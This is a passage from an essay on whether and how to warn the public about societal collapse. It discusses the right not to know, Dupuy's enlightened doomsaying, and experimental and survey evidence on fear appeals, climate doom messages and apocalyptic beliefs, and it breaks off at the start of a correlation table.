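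Critics find a right not to know incoherent. They argue that if autonomy gives people a right to information because they need it to run their lives, it can hardly also give them a right to refuse it. In work that Bortolotti builds on, Matti Häyry and Tuija Takala reply that "autonomy" has two meanings. Refusing information conflicts with autonomy if the word means deciding on the best information available, but not if it means deciding on whatever grounds one likes, so long as nobody else gets hurt.

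Many who accept that such refusals matter do not think they should always be respected. Juha Räikkä has discussed the question as one about freedom. Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, argues that not wanting to know is a preference rather than a right, and that doctors should weigh it with other considerations. The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes holds that because people are autonomous, they sometimes have a duty to know about their genetic disorders. Takala and Häyry (2000), in *Genetic Ignorance, Moral Obligations and Social Duties*, extend Rhodes's analysis to the consequences of ignorance. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, argues that patients may have such an obligation when their ignorance burdens others, including a publicly funded health service.

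By the same reasoning, voters have some obligation to know about a danger they could reduce together, but none to learn about one that nobody can reduce. A person's claim to be left in peace is therefore strongest against warnings that nothing can be done.

A doctor can respect a patient's right not to know, but someone issuing a public warning can't do the same for each member of the audience. When James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced, he asked the researchers to leave out a gene that indicates the risk of Alzheimer's disease and not to tell him the result. A newspaper can't withhold a warning from only the readers who don't want it, because every reader gets the same copy. Asking first doesn't work either, because a scientist who asks television viewers whether they want to know when society will collapse has already implied that it will.

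Bortolotti describes a closer parallel. Francis and his son George may both carry the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain illness. George wants a test and Francis does not want to know, but if George has the gene, Francis must have it too, and George would find it hard to hide the result. One of them will not get what he wants. A country contains millions of people like each of them, and withholding a warning of collapse for Francis's sake leaves George with nobody to ask. A speaker can correct that silence by telling George next year, though George will have lost a year's notice, but cannot take back a warning Francis has already heard.

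People who try to avoid warnings of collapse can also miss information they need, a side effect that those who issue the warnings may not intend. In *Embodied Irrationality?*, Arfini and Magnani (2021) distinguish "knowledge avoidance" from "willful ignorance". Someone who avoids knowledge declines a specific piece of information that she would have to seek out, such as a test result, and knows why she is declining it. Arfini and Magnani think this can be rational and can even increase her autonomy. Someone who is willfully ignorant avoids every situation in which she might find something out. Forecasts of collapse reach people who haven't looked for them. To be sure of missing them, a man would have to avoid the news and many of his friends, and he would then also miss a flood warning for his own street.

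### Nine in ten would rather not hear

The best-known figures on how many people are like Francis come from *Cassandra's Regret*, a 2017 paper by Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero. A survey company interviewed 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain face to face, in samples that matched each country's population by age, sex, region and size of town. Interviewers asked about five bad events and five pleasant or neutral ones. The questions about death took the form "Would you want to know today when you will die?"

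| Would you want to know... | "No", Germany | "No", Spain |
|---|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| from what cause your partner will die? | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| from what cause you will die? | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| (if newly married) whether your marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% | 85.8% |

People refused pleasant news less often. About 40% of Germans did not want to know the sex of an unborn child, and 77% did not want a friend to tell them the result of a recorded football match they were watching. Only about 1% of people wanted to know everything on the list.

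Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero propose that people decide whether to learn something by trying to avoid regret. They judge how much better or worse each possible answer would be than not knowing, which counts as zero. They then choose the option whose worst possible regret is smaller. In one example, a fifty-year-old man considers whether to learn the date of his death. Hearing that he will die early would be worth −50 to him, an average lifespan 0 and a long life +20. He doesn't ask, because his worst possible regret is 50 if he asks and only 20, for missing good news, if he doesn't.

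That calculation does not depend on probabilities. He declines even if an early death is very unlikely, whereas the earlier model of a hearer's gains and losses depended heavily on how likely the disaster was. The public may therefore not want a warning that would do it good on average.

The theory can predict either that a person would want to know whether collapse is coming or that he would rather not. Suppose a man could learn whether society will collapse by 2040. If "yes" is worth −50 to him and "no" is worth +20, he would rather not hear. If "yes" would let him move his family somewhere safer, it might be worth +30, and he would have no reason to decline. The psychologists did not measure such values. They tested the theory indirectly, predicting that people who avoid gambles and people who buy optional insurance would more often choose ignorance. The predictions mostly held (in 33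 of 40 comparisons for insurance), but the differences were typically two to four percentage points, and a generally cautious temperament could produce the same pattern.

The near-90% figure doesn't show that people would reject public warnings. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero picked events that seemed likely to make people choose ignorance, and left out those that everyone would want to know about, such as winning lottery numbers. All five bad events were private, and there isn't much you can do about the date of your death once an oracle has told you it. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero note that in studies of real tests for diseases and infections, only 10% to 30% of people typically refuse. In one study in Malawi, 20% of adults at risk of HIV chose not to learn their results, even when researchers offered them money. HIV testing is a better comparison for a warning of collapse than the date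 of one's death is, unless people can no longer prevent the collapse.

Answers also vary between surveys. A Halloween poll by YouGov found that 27% of Britons, and 40% of those aged 18 to 24, would like to know when they will die, how, or both. In the German interviews, only 4% wanted to know when they would die and 6% from what cause. The German question may have felt more real than one on a screen because an interviewer asked it in person, in the respondent's home, and it included the word "today".

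We also can't infer from these answers whether people would want to know about a coming collapse. People who did not want to know when they would die very rarely wanted to know how, but answers about death only weakly predicted answers about divorce. Answers about collapse might resemble those about death, those about divorce, or neither.

The study undermines one common defence of warnings, "I would want to know". People who say this may well be sincere, but they are probably unusual in wanting to know. *Ethical implications of anticipating and witnessing societal collapse* (Leighton and Bendell, 2022) reports on an online discussion among scholars, most of whom took collapse seriously enough to have made it part of their work. Nearly all thought it important for the public to know about discussions of collapse and take part in them. One proposed telling the truth to anyone who will listen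 and trusting that those able to hear it will do so.

A member of the protest group Extinction Rebellion asked whether educating people about collapse might cause panic and do more harm than good. A researcher on right-wing movements warned that fascists love the idea of collapse because they connect it with seizing power and race war. Leighton and Bendell conclude that the subject has to enter public conversation, but admit it is "far from clear" how to manage this without suppressing the truth.

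They also acknowledge that most of the participants were white, Western and middle-class. A bigger problem is that the participants were people who give warnings, so their near-agreement is no evidence that the people who hear the warnings consent. One participant said he lets himself think about collapse only some of the time, because otherwise it is too much. That is sensible, but someone who happens to see a forecast on the bus has no chance to choose when to think about it.

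### Warnings that are meant to prove false

Hans Jonas held that prophecies of doom should have priority over prophecies of bliss. This is mainly a rule for choosing between conflicting forecasts, though readers can easily mistake it for advice to frighten people. We have to decide whether to use a powerful technology without being able to foresee its distant effects. If the worst forecast includes the end of humanity, Jonas thought we should act on it even though a happier one might be correct, because nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's existence. We can do without a benefit, or have it later, but we cannot recover from extinction.

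Jonas's rule is a guide to action, not to belief. A town council can turn down a chemical plant because of a 1% chance of an explosion without announcing that the plant would explode. Someone who uses the rule to justify telling the public that doom is *probable* has gone beyond caution to make a factual claim, which needs its own evidence.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who draws heavily on Jonas, thinks that caution of this sort fails because people do not believe what they know. Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 war with Germany had seemed both probable and impossible. Dupuy argues that we treat the future as unreal, so a merely possible disaster doesn't move us. He therefore proposes "enlightened doomsaying", in which we picture the disaster as already fixed in the future and look back on the present from a time after it.

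Günther Anders's version of the story of Noah, which Dupuy retells in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, shows how such a warning is supposed to work. Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if a child or wife had died, and goes into the city. When people ask who is dead, he answers that they are, and when they ask when it happened, he says "Tomorrow". He is mourning them today because nobody will be left to do it afterwards. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build an ark, so that Noah's prophecy "may become false".

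Dupuy himself recognizes that a disaster has to look certain for people to believe in it, but that if they believe and act, it doesn't happen, and so was never certain. His solution is to announce a future disaster that people's actions will prevent, "barring an accident". However well people respond, a very small probability of disaster remains, which he calls ε (epsilon), so they still have something to fear. If ε were zero, the warning would cancel itself. Dupuy insists that this makes sense only if we give up the ordinary picture of time as a set of branching paths, and he compares the result to two states existing together in quantum mechanics.

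Most hearers will still hold the ordinary picture of time, so it matters what they take the words to mean. Suppose a speaker thinks that disaster is 90% likely if nobody acts and 2% likely if enough people do. She can honestly say both. If she instead says that the disaster is coming and nothing will stop it, she is trying to make others believe something she doesn't believe herself. Kant's and Bok's arguments then apply to her as much as to an official who says that all is well. Her good intentions don't change that, since the official has good intentions too.

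Dupuy could reply that he isn't lying, because he accepts the metaphysics and has published it. That defends him and anyone who tries the exercise knowing what it is, but not a campaigner who presents the catastrophe as certain without explaining the philosophy. Dupuy gives the rush-hour traffic report as an everyday example of a forecast meant to prevent what it predicts, since it steers drivers away from the busiest roads. Nobody feels deceived, because every driver understands that the jam will be smaller if people stay away.

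Fatalism also might not work. Dupuy cites an English researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk to the extent that they think solutions exist. This fits the story of Noah, in which the carpenter who believed the warning had an ark to build. If the finding is right, a warning that rules out any solution should meet with more disbelief.

The people who believe such a warning bear the harm when it succeeds. The woman in the earlier example, which used invented numbers, stood to lose 0.9 years of good life to changed plans and dread if no collapse came. A successful warning prevents the collapse, and so brings about that loss. She shares in the benefit, but so does her brother-in-law, who dismissed the warning and loses nothing.

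A listener who changes her plans after hearing an honest estimate has at least chosen to take that risk. But if the speaker claimed a certainty he didn't have, he used her belief as a tool in a way she could not have agreed to, so she may have a complaint even if she is better off.

### Children

The right not to know is meant for people who can choose what they hear. An adult can turn off the television or look for a second opinion, but an eight-year-old hears whatever her parents, her teachers and the older children on the bus happen to say, and she can't easily tell a careful forecast from a wild one. Someone else has to protect this right for her until she is old enough to choose for herself.

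Geneticists face a similar problem. They generally will not test a healthy child for Huntington's disease, because no treatment depends on finding out early and the child may prefer, as an adult, not to know. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called the underlying idea a child's right to an open future. A forecast of collapse differs because it gives a date. If a girl is eight in 2026 and the forecast is for 2040, waiting until she is eighteen uses up ten of her fourteen years' notice. But an eight-year-old can do little with that notice, and her parents can move house, save money, or teach her to swim and grow vegetables without telling her why.

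This supports telling parents the forecast and not volunteering it to small children, but it doesn't justify lying to a child who asks. Sidgwick remarked that nobody seems to hesitate to tell children fictions about subjects they are better off not knowing about, and doing so may not harm a four-year-old. But a fifteen-year-old who is told that scientists aren't worried can find out in under a minute that this is false, and she will take her next question to someone else. An overly bleak answer could also harm her more than a younger child, because she is choosing what to study and could give up on it altogether.

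Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, advise people who warn the public about extinction to talk about children and grandchildren, because distant generations are too abstract. They would also like people to think about death and extinction earlier in life, though they accept that nobody can be forced to. Warnings about grandchildren probably work on grandparents, but children can also read posters questioning whether they will live to grow up.

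The problem is most acute in schools, because pupils can't leave the room. A teacher who presents a forecast of collapse therefore owes her class more care than a newspaper owes its readers. She can teach the evidence on climate change or nuclear weapons, including the bad outcomes, as she would any other hard subject. But if she also thinks her pupils will not live to be forty, that is her own forecast, and she should not impose it on them.

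## Experiments with frightening messages

To find out what a warning does to people, researchers can give it to a randomly chosen half of a group and then compare the two halves. Because the choice doesn't depend on how anxious or hopeful people already are, a difference too large to be chance must come from the message. Psychologists have run hundreds of such experiments since the 1950s. Most of the experiments tested whether frightening people gets them to stop smoking, use condoms or drive more carefully, so researchers recorded people's intentions far more often than their feelings.

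### Threat first, then efficacy

Some people act on an alarming message and others resist it. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three forms of resistance that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. People stopped paying attention, became hostile to the speaker and rejected the arguments, or avoided the subject by forgetting the message and playing down the danger.

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation called the extended parallel process model. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid, and the fear leads them to judge their efficacy, meaning whether the advice works and whether they could follow it. A smoker, for example, may be sure that quitting prevents cancer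 but doubt that he can quit.

If she thinks she can deal with the threat, she tries to reduce the danger, which Witte calls danger control. If she thinks she can't, she reduces her fear instead, by the methods that Janis and Feshbach described. Witte calls this fear control.

Suppose a woman reads that food supplies will probably fail by 2040. The model predicts that she will consider calling someone if the article explains how her town could store grain and whom to call about it. If the article says instead that nothing will help, the model predicts she will decide the writer is a crank or stop reading.

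Witte developed the model for health campaigns, where fear control is a failure because a smoker who talks himself out of his fear can still get cancer. It is less clearly a failure when someone hears about a collapse that nobody can prevent. Dismissing the forecast as nonsense lets her sleep better, though she may miss the chance to use her remaining years differently. The person most at risk of harm finds the forecast convincing, sees nothing she can do, and can't talk herself out of it. Witte's model is little help in predicting what happens to her next.

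### Does fear backfire?

Researchers have pooled these experiments several times. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals persuade people better than weak ones. Behaviour changed most when a strong fear appeal came with a message that people could act effectively against the threat. Strong fear appeals that gave people little sense that they could do so produced the most defensiveness, as the model predicts.

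In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. For each sample, they combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score and compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. They report the difference as *d*, the gap between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

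| What they compared | *d* | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| More frightening message against a milder one or none | 0.29 | 248 |
| The same, where the message included a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
| The same, where it did not | 0.21 | 154 |
| The same, where it asked for a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| The same, where it asked for a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 | 166 |
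| Very frightening message against a moderately frightening one | −0.05 | 21 |
| How afraid people said they were | 1.00 | 71 |

A *d* of 0.29 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would be closer to its advice about 58% of the time, against 50% if the message had no effect. Very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, although this estimate is rough because it comes from only 21 samples.

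Some theorists had predicted that a frightening message with no statement about efficacy would push people away from its advice. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages still worked on average, but less well, and identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Individual results varied widely. In one pair of samples of about 280 people each, an anti-smoking message had no effect on intentions without an efficacy statement (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect with one (0.81). The least effective group of messages mentioned death and asked people to give up something that raised their self-esteem, such as tanning. Their average effect was −0.11, but with only 18 samples the true figure could easily be zero or slightly positive.

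*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over this verdict, in which Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Individual fear appeals have also backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which parents who saw pictures of children sick with vaccine-preventable diseases became more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

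The bigger problem in judging whether warnings harm people is that these researchers count a message as backfiring if people move away from its advice. A message that made every reader miserable but got them all to book a blood test would count as a complete success. Only 71 of the 248 samples include any measure of fear, and researchers mostly used it to check that their message was frightening enough. It usually was, since the effect on fear was large (*d* = 1.00). The only emotional effect this literature establishes is therefore fear that lasts at least a few minutes.

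We know little about later effects, because in about four fifths of the samples researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message. A newer review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covers 54 articles, most of them from 2020 or later, and reports mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

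Fear appeals also differ from many warnings of collapse because they recommend something the reader can do to reduce her own risk, such as using a condom or booking a scan. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, where one person's action barely changes the danger. Results on topics such as dental hygiene may therefore not apply to forecasts that civilisation will fail.

### A doom message in 63 countries

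The largest experiment on a message of this kind compared eleven ways of talking about climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. Each participant saw one of the eleven, except for a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

One of the eleven was openly a "doom and gloom" message, with pictures. It told readers that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought. It said that anyone who feared only starving polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface", because today's young adults could live to see far worse.

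| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Effect of the doom message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Ratings of four statements, such as that climate change is a global emergency | None on average |
| Policy support | Ratings of nine policies, such as carbon taxes | None on average, but a fall among people with low or moderate belief |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a tip about eating less meat and dairy | Up 12.1%, the largest gain of the eleven |
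| Tree planting | Pages of a tedious number task, each of which paid for a real tree | Down |

The two findings of no average effect come from *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action*, a Scientific American article by members of the team.

In the tree-planting task, participants searched pages of sixty numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could do up to eight pages and stop whenever they liked. Half did all eight, and the average was 5.2 pages. None of the eleven messages increased planting on average, and several, including the doom message, reduced it.

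In Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), members of the team call the doom message "the absolute worst for motivating action" and take the result to show that critics are right to worry about demoralising the public. The experiment supports that reading less strongly. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, so participants who received them may have had less patience left for hunting numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five other messages now appeared to increase planting.

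One of the messages that reduced tree planting was also not gloomy. It asked people to write a letter to a child who would open it in 2055, describing everything they had done to leave behind a healthy planet. The letter raised support for climate policy more than any other message in the tournament. Fatigue would explain why people planted fewer trees both after reading a frightening message and after writing about their own good deeds, while despair would explain only the first result.

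Readers of the doom message were more willing to post something about climate change, including readers who doubted that it was happening. They agreed to post a practical tip about food, not the doom message, so the experiment doesn't show that frightening texts spread further. But if alarmed people also pass on what alarmed them, each warning will reach many more people than its author addressed, and most of those people won't have asked for it.

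The tournament came close to measuring whether the doom message harmed its readers. Before and after the message, they rated how hopeful, anxious, depressed, scared, indifferent, angry, helpless and guilty they felt about climate change. About 5,000 people must have answered both times. The main article reports the message's effects on sharing and tree planting, but not on those feelings. Readers of the other messages did not answer these questions, so there is no comparison group for even a large change.

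The team also ran a linked experiment in which behavioural scientists and members of the public predicted the results for American participants. The scientists predicted the effects on belief and policy support more accurately than the public did. On tree planting, neither group did better than a simple rule such as "no message will have any effect". This gives some reason to doubt confident claims, from either side, about how alarm affects people's behaviour.

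In a later experiment on about 13,000 Americans, climate messages also changed beliefs more easily than behavior. They did not increase donations to environmental causes, according to a summary by the science-communication group ScienceUpFirst. The most successful messages stressed that scientists agree about the cause of climate change and prepared readers for fake debates about it. An appeal to keep American land pure also did well. The summary does not cover whether any of the messages made readers more anxious or less happy.

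### How people felt afterwards

A few experiments did ask about feelings, and the clearest result comes from Britain. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* divided about 650 people into three groups, one of which read a scientific text. Those readers were much sadder than the control group (*d* = 1.16) and less happy (*d* = 0.73). A randomly chosen reader of the scientific text would be sadder than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 79% of the time. Readers of the scientific text were only slightly less hopeful than people who read a piece of fiction (*d* = 0.22).

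Those are big effects for a single text. They show that plain information can lower a reader's mood even when no campaigner is involved, so sticking to the science doesn't guarantee that a warning is harmless. It's unclear from these results how long the sadness lasted.

Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, tested messages closer to what teenagers see on their phones. They showed Americans aged 14 to 18 one of three 110-second videos in the style of a TikTok selfie, and analysed answers from 932 of them. The same sixteen-year-old actor appeared in all three videos. She began two of them with the damage that climate change does. In the positive version, she then described what she and others had achieved, such as getting the mayor to add bike lanes. In the negative version, she said that nobody cared and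 that she didn't know what to do. In the control video, she talked about a favourite book.

The positive video clearly raised the teenagers' ratings of the statement "I feel hopeful about climate change" on a scale from 0 to 100, while the defeatist video and the one about the book did not. It also produced the largest increase in viewers' sense that they could help. None of the videos changed what the teenagers intended to do over the next six months.

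The results were odd on the trial's main measure, a longer questionnaire about hope. Both climate videos did better than the control, and the defeatist one did about as well as the positive one. This was largely because hope fell among the control group, who had heard about the book. Benoit and colleagues suggest that these teenagers found it absurd to watch something trivial just after answering questions about climate change. Alternatively, scores may drift when people answer the same questions twice in nine minutes. Either way, the results don't show that defeatism gives teenagers hope.

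Anxiety about climate change did not rise after the defeatist video, and scores fell slightly in all three groups. But the questionnaire could hardly have detected a sudden fright. It measures how often thoughts of climate change keep people awake, give them nightmares or stop them finishing their schoolwork, and how often these things happen could not change in the two minutes between questionnaires.

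The researchers may have detected more of an effect with a simpler question, which asked for the first word that came to mind about climate change. Before the videos, the most common answer in the two climate groups was "pollution". Afterwards it was "hope" among those who had seen the positive video and "death" among those who had seen the defeatist one. Only 22 people in each group, about one in ten, gave those answers, and a word association doesn't measure mood. Still, the change to "death" came after healthy teenagers had watched a stranger despair for less than two minutes.

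Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tried to make the future feel personal. They gave 1,654 American parents two accounts of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. One group read the accounts as a policy report. The other two groups read them as AI-written letters, either in the voice of a person living in 2050 or in the voice of the parent's own child, using the child's name.

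The letters increased parents' empathy for people living in 2050 by a little over half a point, but did not affect their support for climate policy or whether they donated a 50-cent bonus to plant trees. Parents who read the letters did not say they felt more fear, guilt or hope than those who read the report. Those who read a letter from their "child" were slightly less relaxed, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Readers of both kinds of letter also thought the good future was less likely, by 0.42 points out of seven for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's.

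That last finding is exploratory, but it suggests that a vivid picture of a better future may not cheer readers up, because they may like the picture more but believe in it less.

The absence of extra fear doesn't show that the warnings were harmless, because every parent, including those in the comparison group, read about the bad future. The experiment compared two ways of telling parents about it and had no group that was told nothing. The analysis also left out anyone who had not opened both accounts. That left 659 parents in the group given the report, 515 in the group given a stranger's letters and 480 in the group given their child's, which suggests that more people gave up on the letters. If parents stopped reading because a letter from their child upset them, the results would understate how upsetting it was.

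*Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024) comes closer to studying the belief that a disaster is both imminent and unavoidable. In this experiment, 1,542 Americans read a paragraph that described climate change as a cliff edge or a minefield. Only some versions mentioned what people could do. The researchers counted readers as doomists if they thought the problem urgent but doubted that anyone would solve it or that their own actions mattered. Either metaphor made a solution seem more feasible without making the problem seem less urgent, but only in the versions that mentioned human action. This fits Witte's model and suggests that dramatic language is not what makes readers fatalistic. The experiment was not designed to show whether fatalistic readers were also unhappier.

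Some similar research has examined warnings of extinction by AI. In three survey experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. But concern about a risk is a judgement as much as a feeling, so someone can move from "somewhat" to "very" concerned about AI without enjoying daily life any less.

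Few experiments measure feelings, even where one would expect them to. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of messages that present environmental damage as a danger to health, found eight randomised trials that recorded any emotional reaction. They measured hope most often. Only two measured fear and two measured worry, and these were too few and too different for the reviewers to combine.

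### Living as if time were short

A warning of collapse also implies that people have less time than they thought, but believing this need not make them miserable. In *Looking to the Future to Appreciate the Present* (2008), the psychologist Jaime Kurtz asked students near the end of college to write about their time there for two weeks. Kurtz described graduation to some of them as very close and to others as still far off, though it was about equally near for all of them. Those who thought of it as close became happier over the two weeks. Kurtz's explanation is that an approaching end gives people a "now or never" reason to do things they have been putting off.

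Kristin Layous and colleagues tried a longer version in *Reframing the Ordinary* (2018). They asked about half of 139 people to live the next month as if it were their last in their city, while the rest recorded what they did each day. Wellbeing rose in the first group compared with the second. People in the first group also felt closer to others, more capable and freer to choose what they did, which seemed to account for the gain.

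These experiments are the best laboratory evidence that B, the benefit of changing one's plans, can be real. They also suggest that some of this benefit doesn't depend on the disaster happening. For example, a woman who visits her sister because she thinks time is short still benefits from the visit if 2040 turns out to be an ordinary year.

But the students were only leaving a campus and would go on with their lives. Nobody told them that their friends would go hungry or that whatever they did next would fail. In the later experiment, people knew the ending was imaginary, so they could enjoy the urgency without the grief. The deadline was also only a few weeks away. Someone who hears a forecast for 2040 in 2026 has fourteen years, which is long enough to put off visiting her sister again and to feel a good deal of dread. A shorter forecast might do more to make her act on what matters to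 her, but it might also frighten her more.

### Minutes of reading and years of dread

In the earlier example of a woman who changed her plans, she lost 0.4 years of good life to dread, half of it in the first year. An experiment that asks about mood straight after a message measures only the beginning of such a loss. The British readers' answers don't show how long their sadness lasted. If it had gone by bedtime, they lost part of a good day. If it returned whenever they read the news for the next ten years, they could lose months of good life.

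One message is also a small addition for people who have already heard many. Participants in the 63-country tournament already held strong beliefs about climate change, averaging almost 86 out of 100. For most of them the doom message was the latest of hundreds, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more. A weak effect could mean that warnings do little or that earlier warnings had already had most of their effect, and randomly choosing who reads the latest one can't show which.

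The messages were also milder than the warnings that worry critics most. The tournament's text described terrors that might happen. The teenager in the defeatist video was at a loss, but she didn't say that her viewers would be dead by thirty. The parents read about a good future as well as a bad one. An experimenter could write something harsher, but participants would be less likely to believe it. A paid survey gives them a paragraph to read, without the trusted source, further reading and like-minded friends that someone who lies awake over a forecast usually has.

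The experiments are better evidence that alarming messages can cause momentary distress than that they do no lasting damage. The large effects on sadness and fear came from measures of how people felt at the time. The reassuring result on anxiety came from a scale on which scores could barely have changed. There was no follow-up, so the large effects don't establish lasting damage either.

Two further experiments address some of these gaps. *Wired to fail*, which its abstract describes as a randomised trial for spring 2026, tests how people respond to a popular explanation for inaction on climate change, that evolution left human minds unfit to deal with distant and abstract threats. Participants read that explanation, an account of successful climate campaigns or an unrelated text, and then answer questions about fatalism and about whether people can solve the problem together. The abstract,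 for a conference in August 2026, gives no results and does not list mood among the outcomes.

Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a larger trial, with 10,000 Americans. Some read scientists' projections of the effects of climate change. Others read the same projections together with forecasts of economic and population growth. The researchers planned to ask about worry, sadness, anxiety, hope and optimism, and to question people again in a second wave. The registry entry dates from October 2025, gives 1 January 2027 as the end of the trial and contains no findings. It also doesn't state the time between the two waves, so it's unclear whether the trial can show if any dread lasts for months.

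## Surveys of people who expect disaster

Experiments measure how people react in the first few minutes after a warning. With surveys, researchers can ask people who have expected a catastrophe for years how they sleep, what they do and whether they like their lives. But these people were not assigned their beliefs at random, so expecting disaster and feeling low may be correlated without one causing the other.

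### A third of Americans

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, developed a questionnaire about how people imagine the end of the world. They tried it out on 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 Americans, nearly a third of whom believed the world would end within their lifetime.

That doesn't mean a third of Americans expect societal collapse. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet explains that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into a utopia, or the destruction of the Earth by a comet. The researchers also sought out Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so their sample may not match the country. Pew Research Center asked American adults about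 one specific ending, the return of Jesus, and only 10% thought it would definitely or probably happen in their lifetime.

The questionnaire measures five aspects of the belief. After answering it, each person read about one randomly chosen type of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They then said how severe it was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the extreme actions included spending 10% of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

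| Aspect of the belief | What it measures | What higher scores went with |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Seeing the risk as more severe, and more support for extreme action |
| Human causes | Whether people will bring it about | Seeing the risk as more severe |
| Divine causes | Whether God or another supernatural force will | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | More support for extreme action |
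| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be good or bad | For those who thought it good, more tolerance of risk and more support for extreme action |

On average, people who thought the world was about to end were keener than others to do something about it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) explains that these links remained when the researchers took account of neuroticism (a lasting tendency towards negative emotions) and political conservatism. But telling a pollster that you would accept martial law is very different from acting, and it's not obvious that a warning has done someone good if it makes her want to overthrow the government.

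The last two aspects might affect how well people bear the belief. Billet told DW that people who think they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and who expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. This is plausible, because someone who expects God to restore the Earth has something to look forward to, and someone who thinks her actions matter has something to do in the meantime. But the survey measured how much risk people would accept, not how happy they were. People who hear secular warnings are also unlikely to have much of this comfort, because nonreligious people rarely thought the end would be good. A speaker could honestly tell them that they have a part to play, but could hardly promise that a utopia will follow the collapse.

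Billet says in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. The survey didn't test that, and its result on how close people think the end is suggests the opposite. Younger people did tend to hold stronger beliefs about the end of the world, though UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* notes exceptions among evangelical Protestants and Muslims.

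### Too late, hopeless or stressed

Surveys about climate change give different results depending on what they ask. Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reports a nationally representative survey of 1,431 Canadians from late summer 2025. Only 11% to 12% were "climate doomers", who believed that climate action no longer matters. Western Standard reports that 37% of Canadians felt hopeless about climate change in a survey for the federal environment department. Statistics Canada (2026) found that 30% felt stressed about it at least once a month.

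A ninth of Canadians despair about the climate if despair means believing that effort is useless, and more than a third do if it means feeling hopeless. The two figures are compatible if many people who feel hopeless don't conclude that effort is useless. Someone might report feeling hopeless after a summer of wildfire smoke and still vote for a carbon tax. The lower figure is probably more relevant to whether people who hear warnings can still act, and the higher one to their mood.

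Researchers elsewhere have found similarly small groups who think it is too late. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* grouped people in England aged 50 and over by their answers to several questions and labelled 11.1% of them "risk-aware but fatalistic". In *Perspectives on climate action and the changing burden of infectious diseases*, about one in eight young Italian doctors and medical students thought nothing more could be done to limit the consequences of the climate crisis, although almost all of them considered it important and urgent.

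Canadians also guessed that 42% of their compatriots were doomers, more than three times the real share. This overestimate could itself do harm, because a person who thinks nearly half her neighbours have given up has less reason to believe that a joint effort would work, even if she hasn't given up herself. Social media may contribute to the overestimate, since doomers were more common among heavy users and made up as many as 37% of those on Bluesky. It isn't possible to tell from Ross's figures whether people became doomers by reading such sites or went there because they already were.

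### Worry and hopelessness

None of these surveys establishes whether people who expect disaster are unhappy. Saalwirth (2026), in *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, asked two groups of German adults (339 and 313 people) about their feelings on climate change, their wellbeing and how often they took actions such as making personal sacrifices for the environment. The second group also answered separate questions about their own future and the world's.

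The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing one score is no help in predicting the other.

| | Emotional wellbeing | Life satisfaction | Environmental action |
|---|---|---|---|
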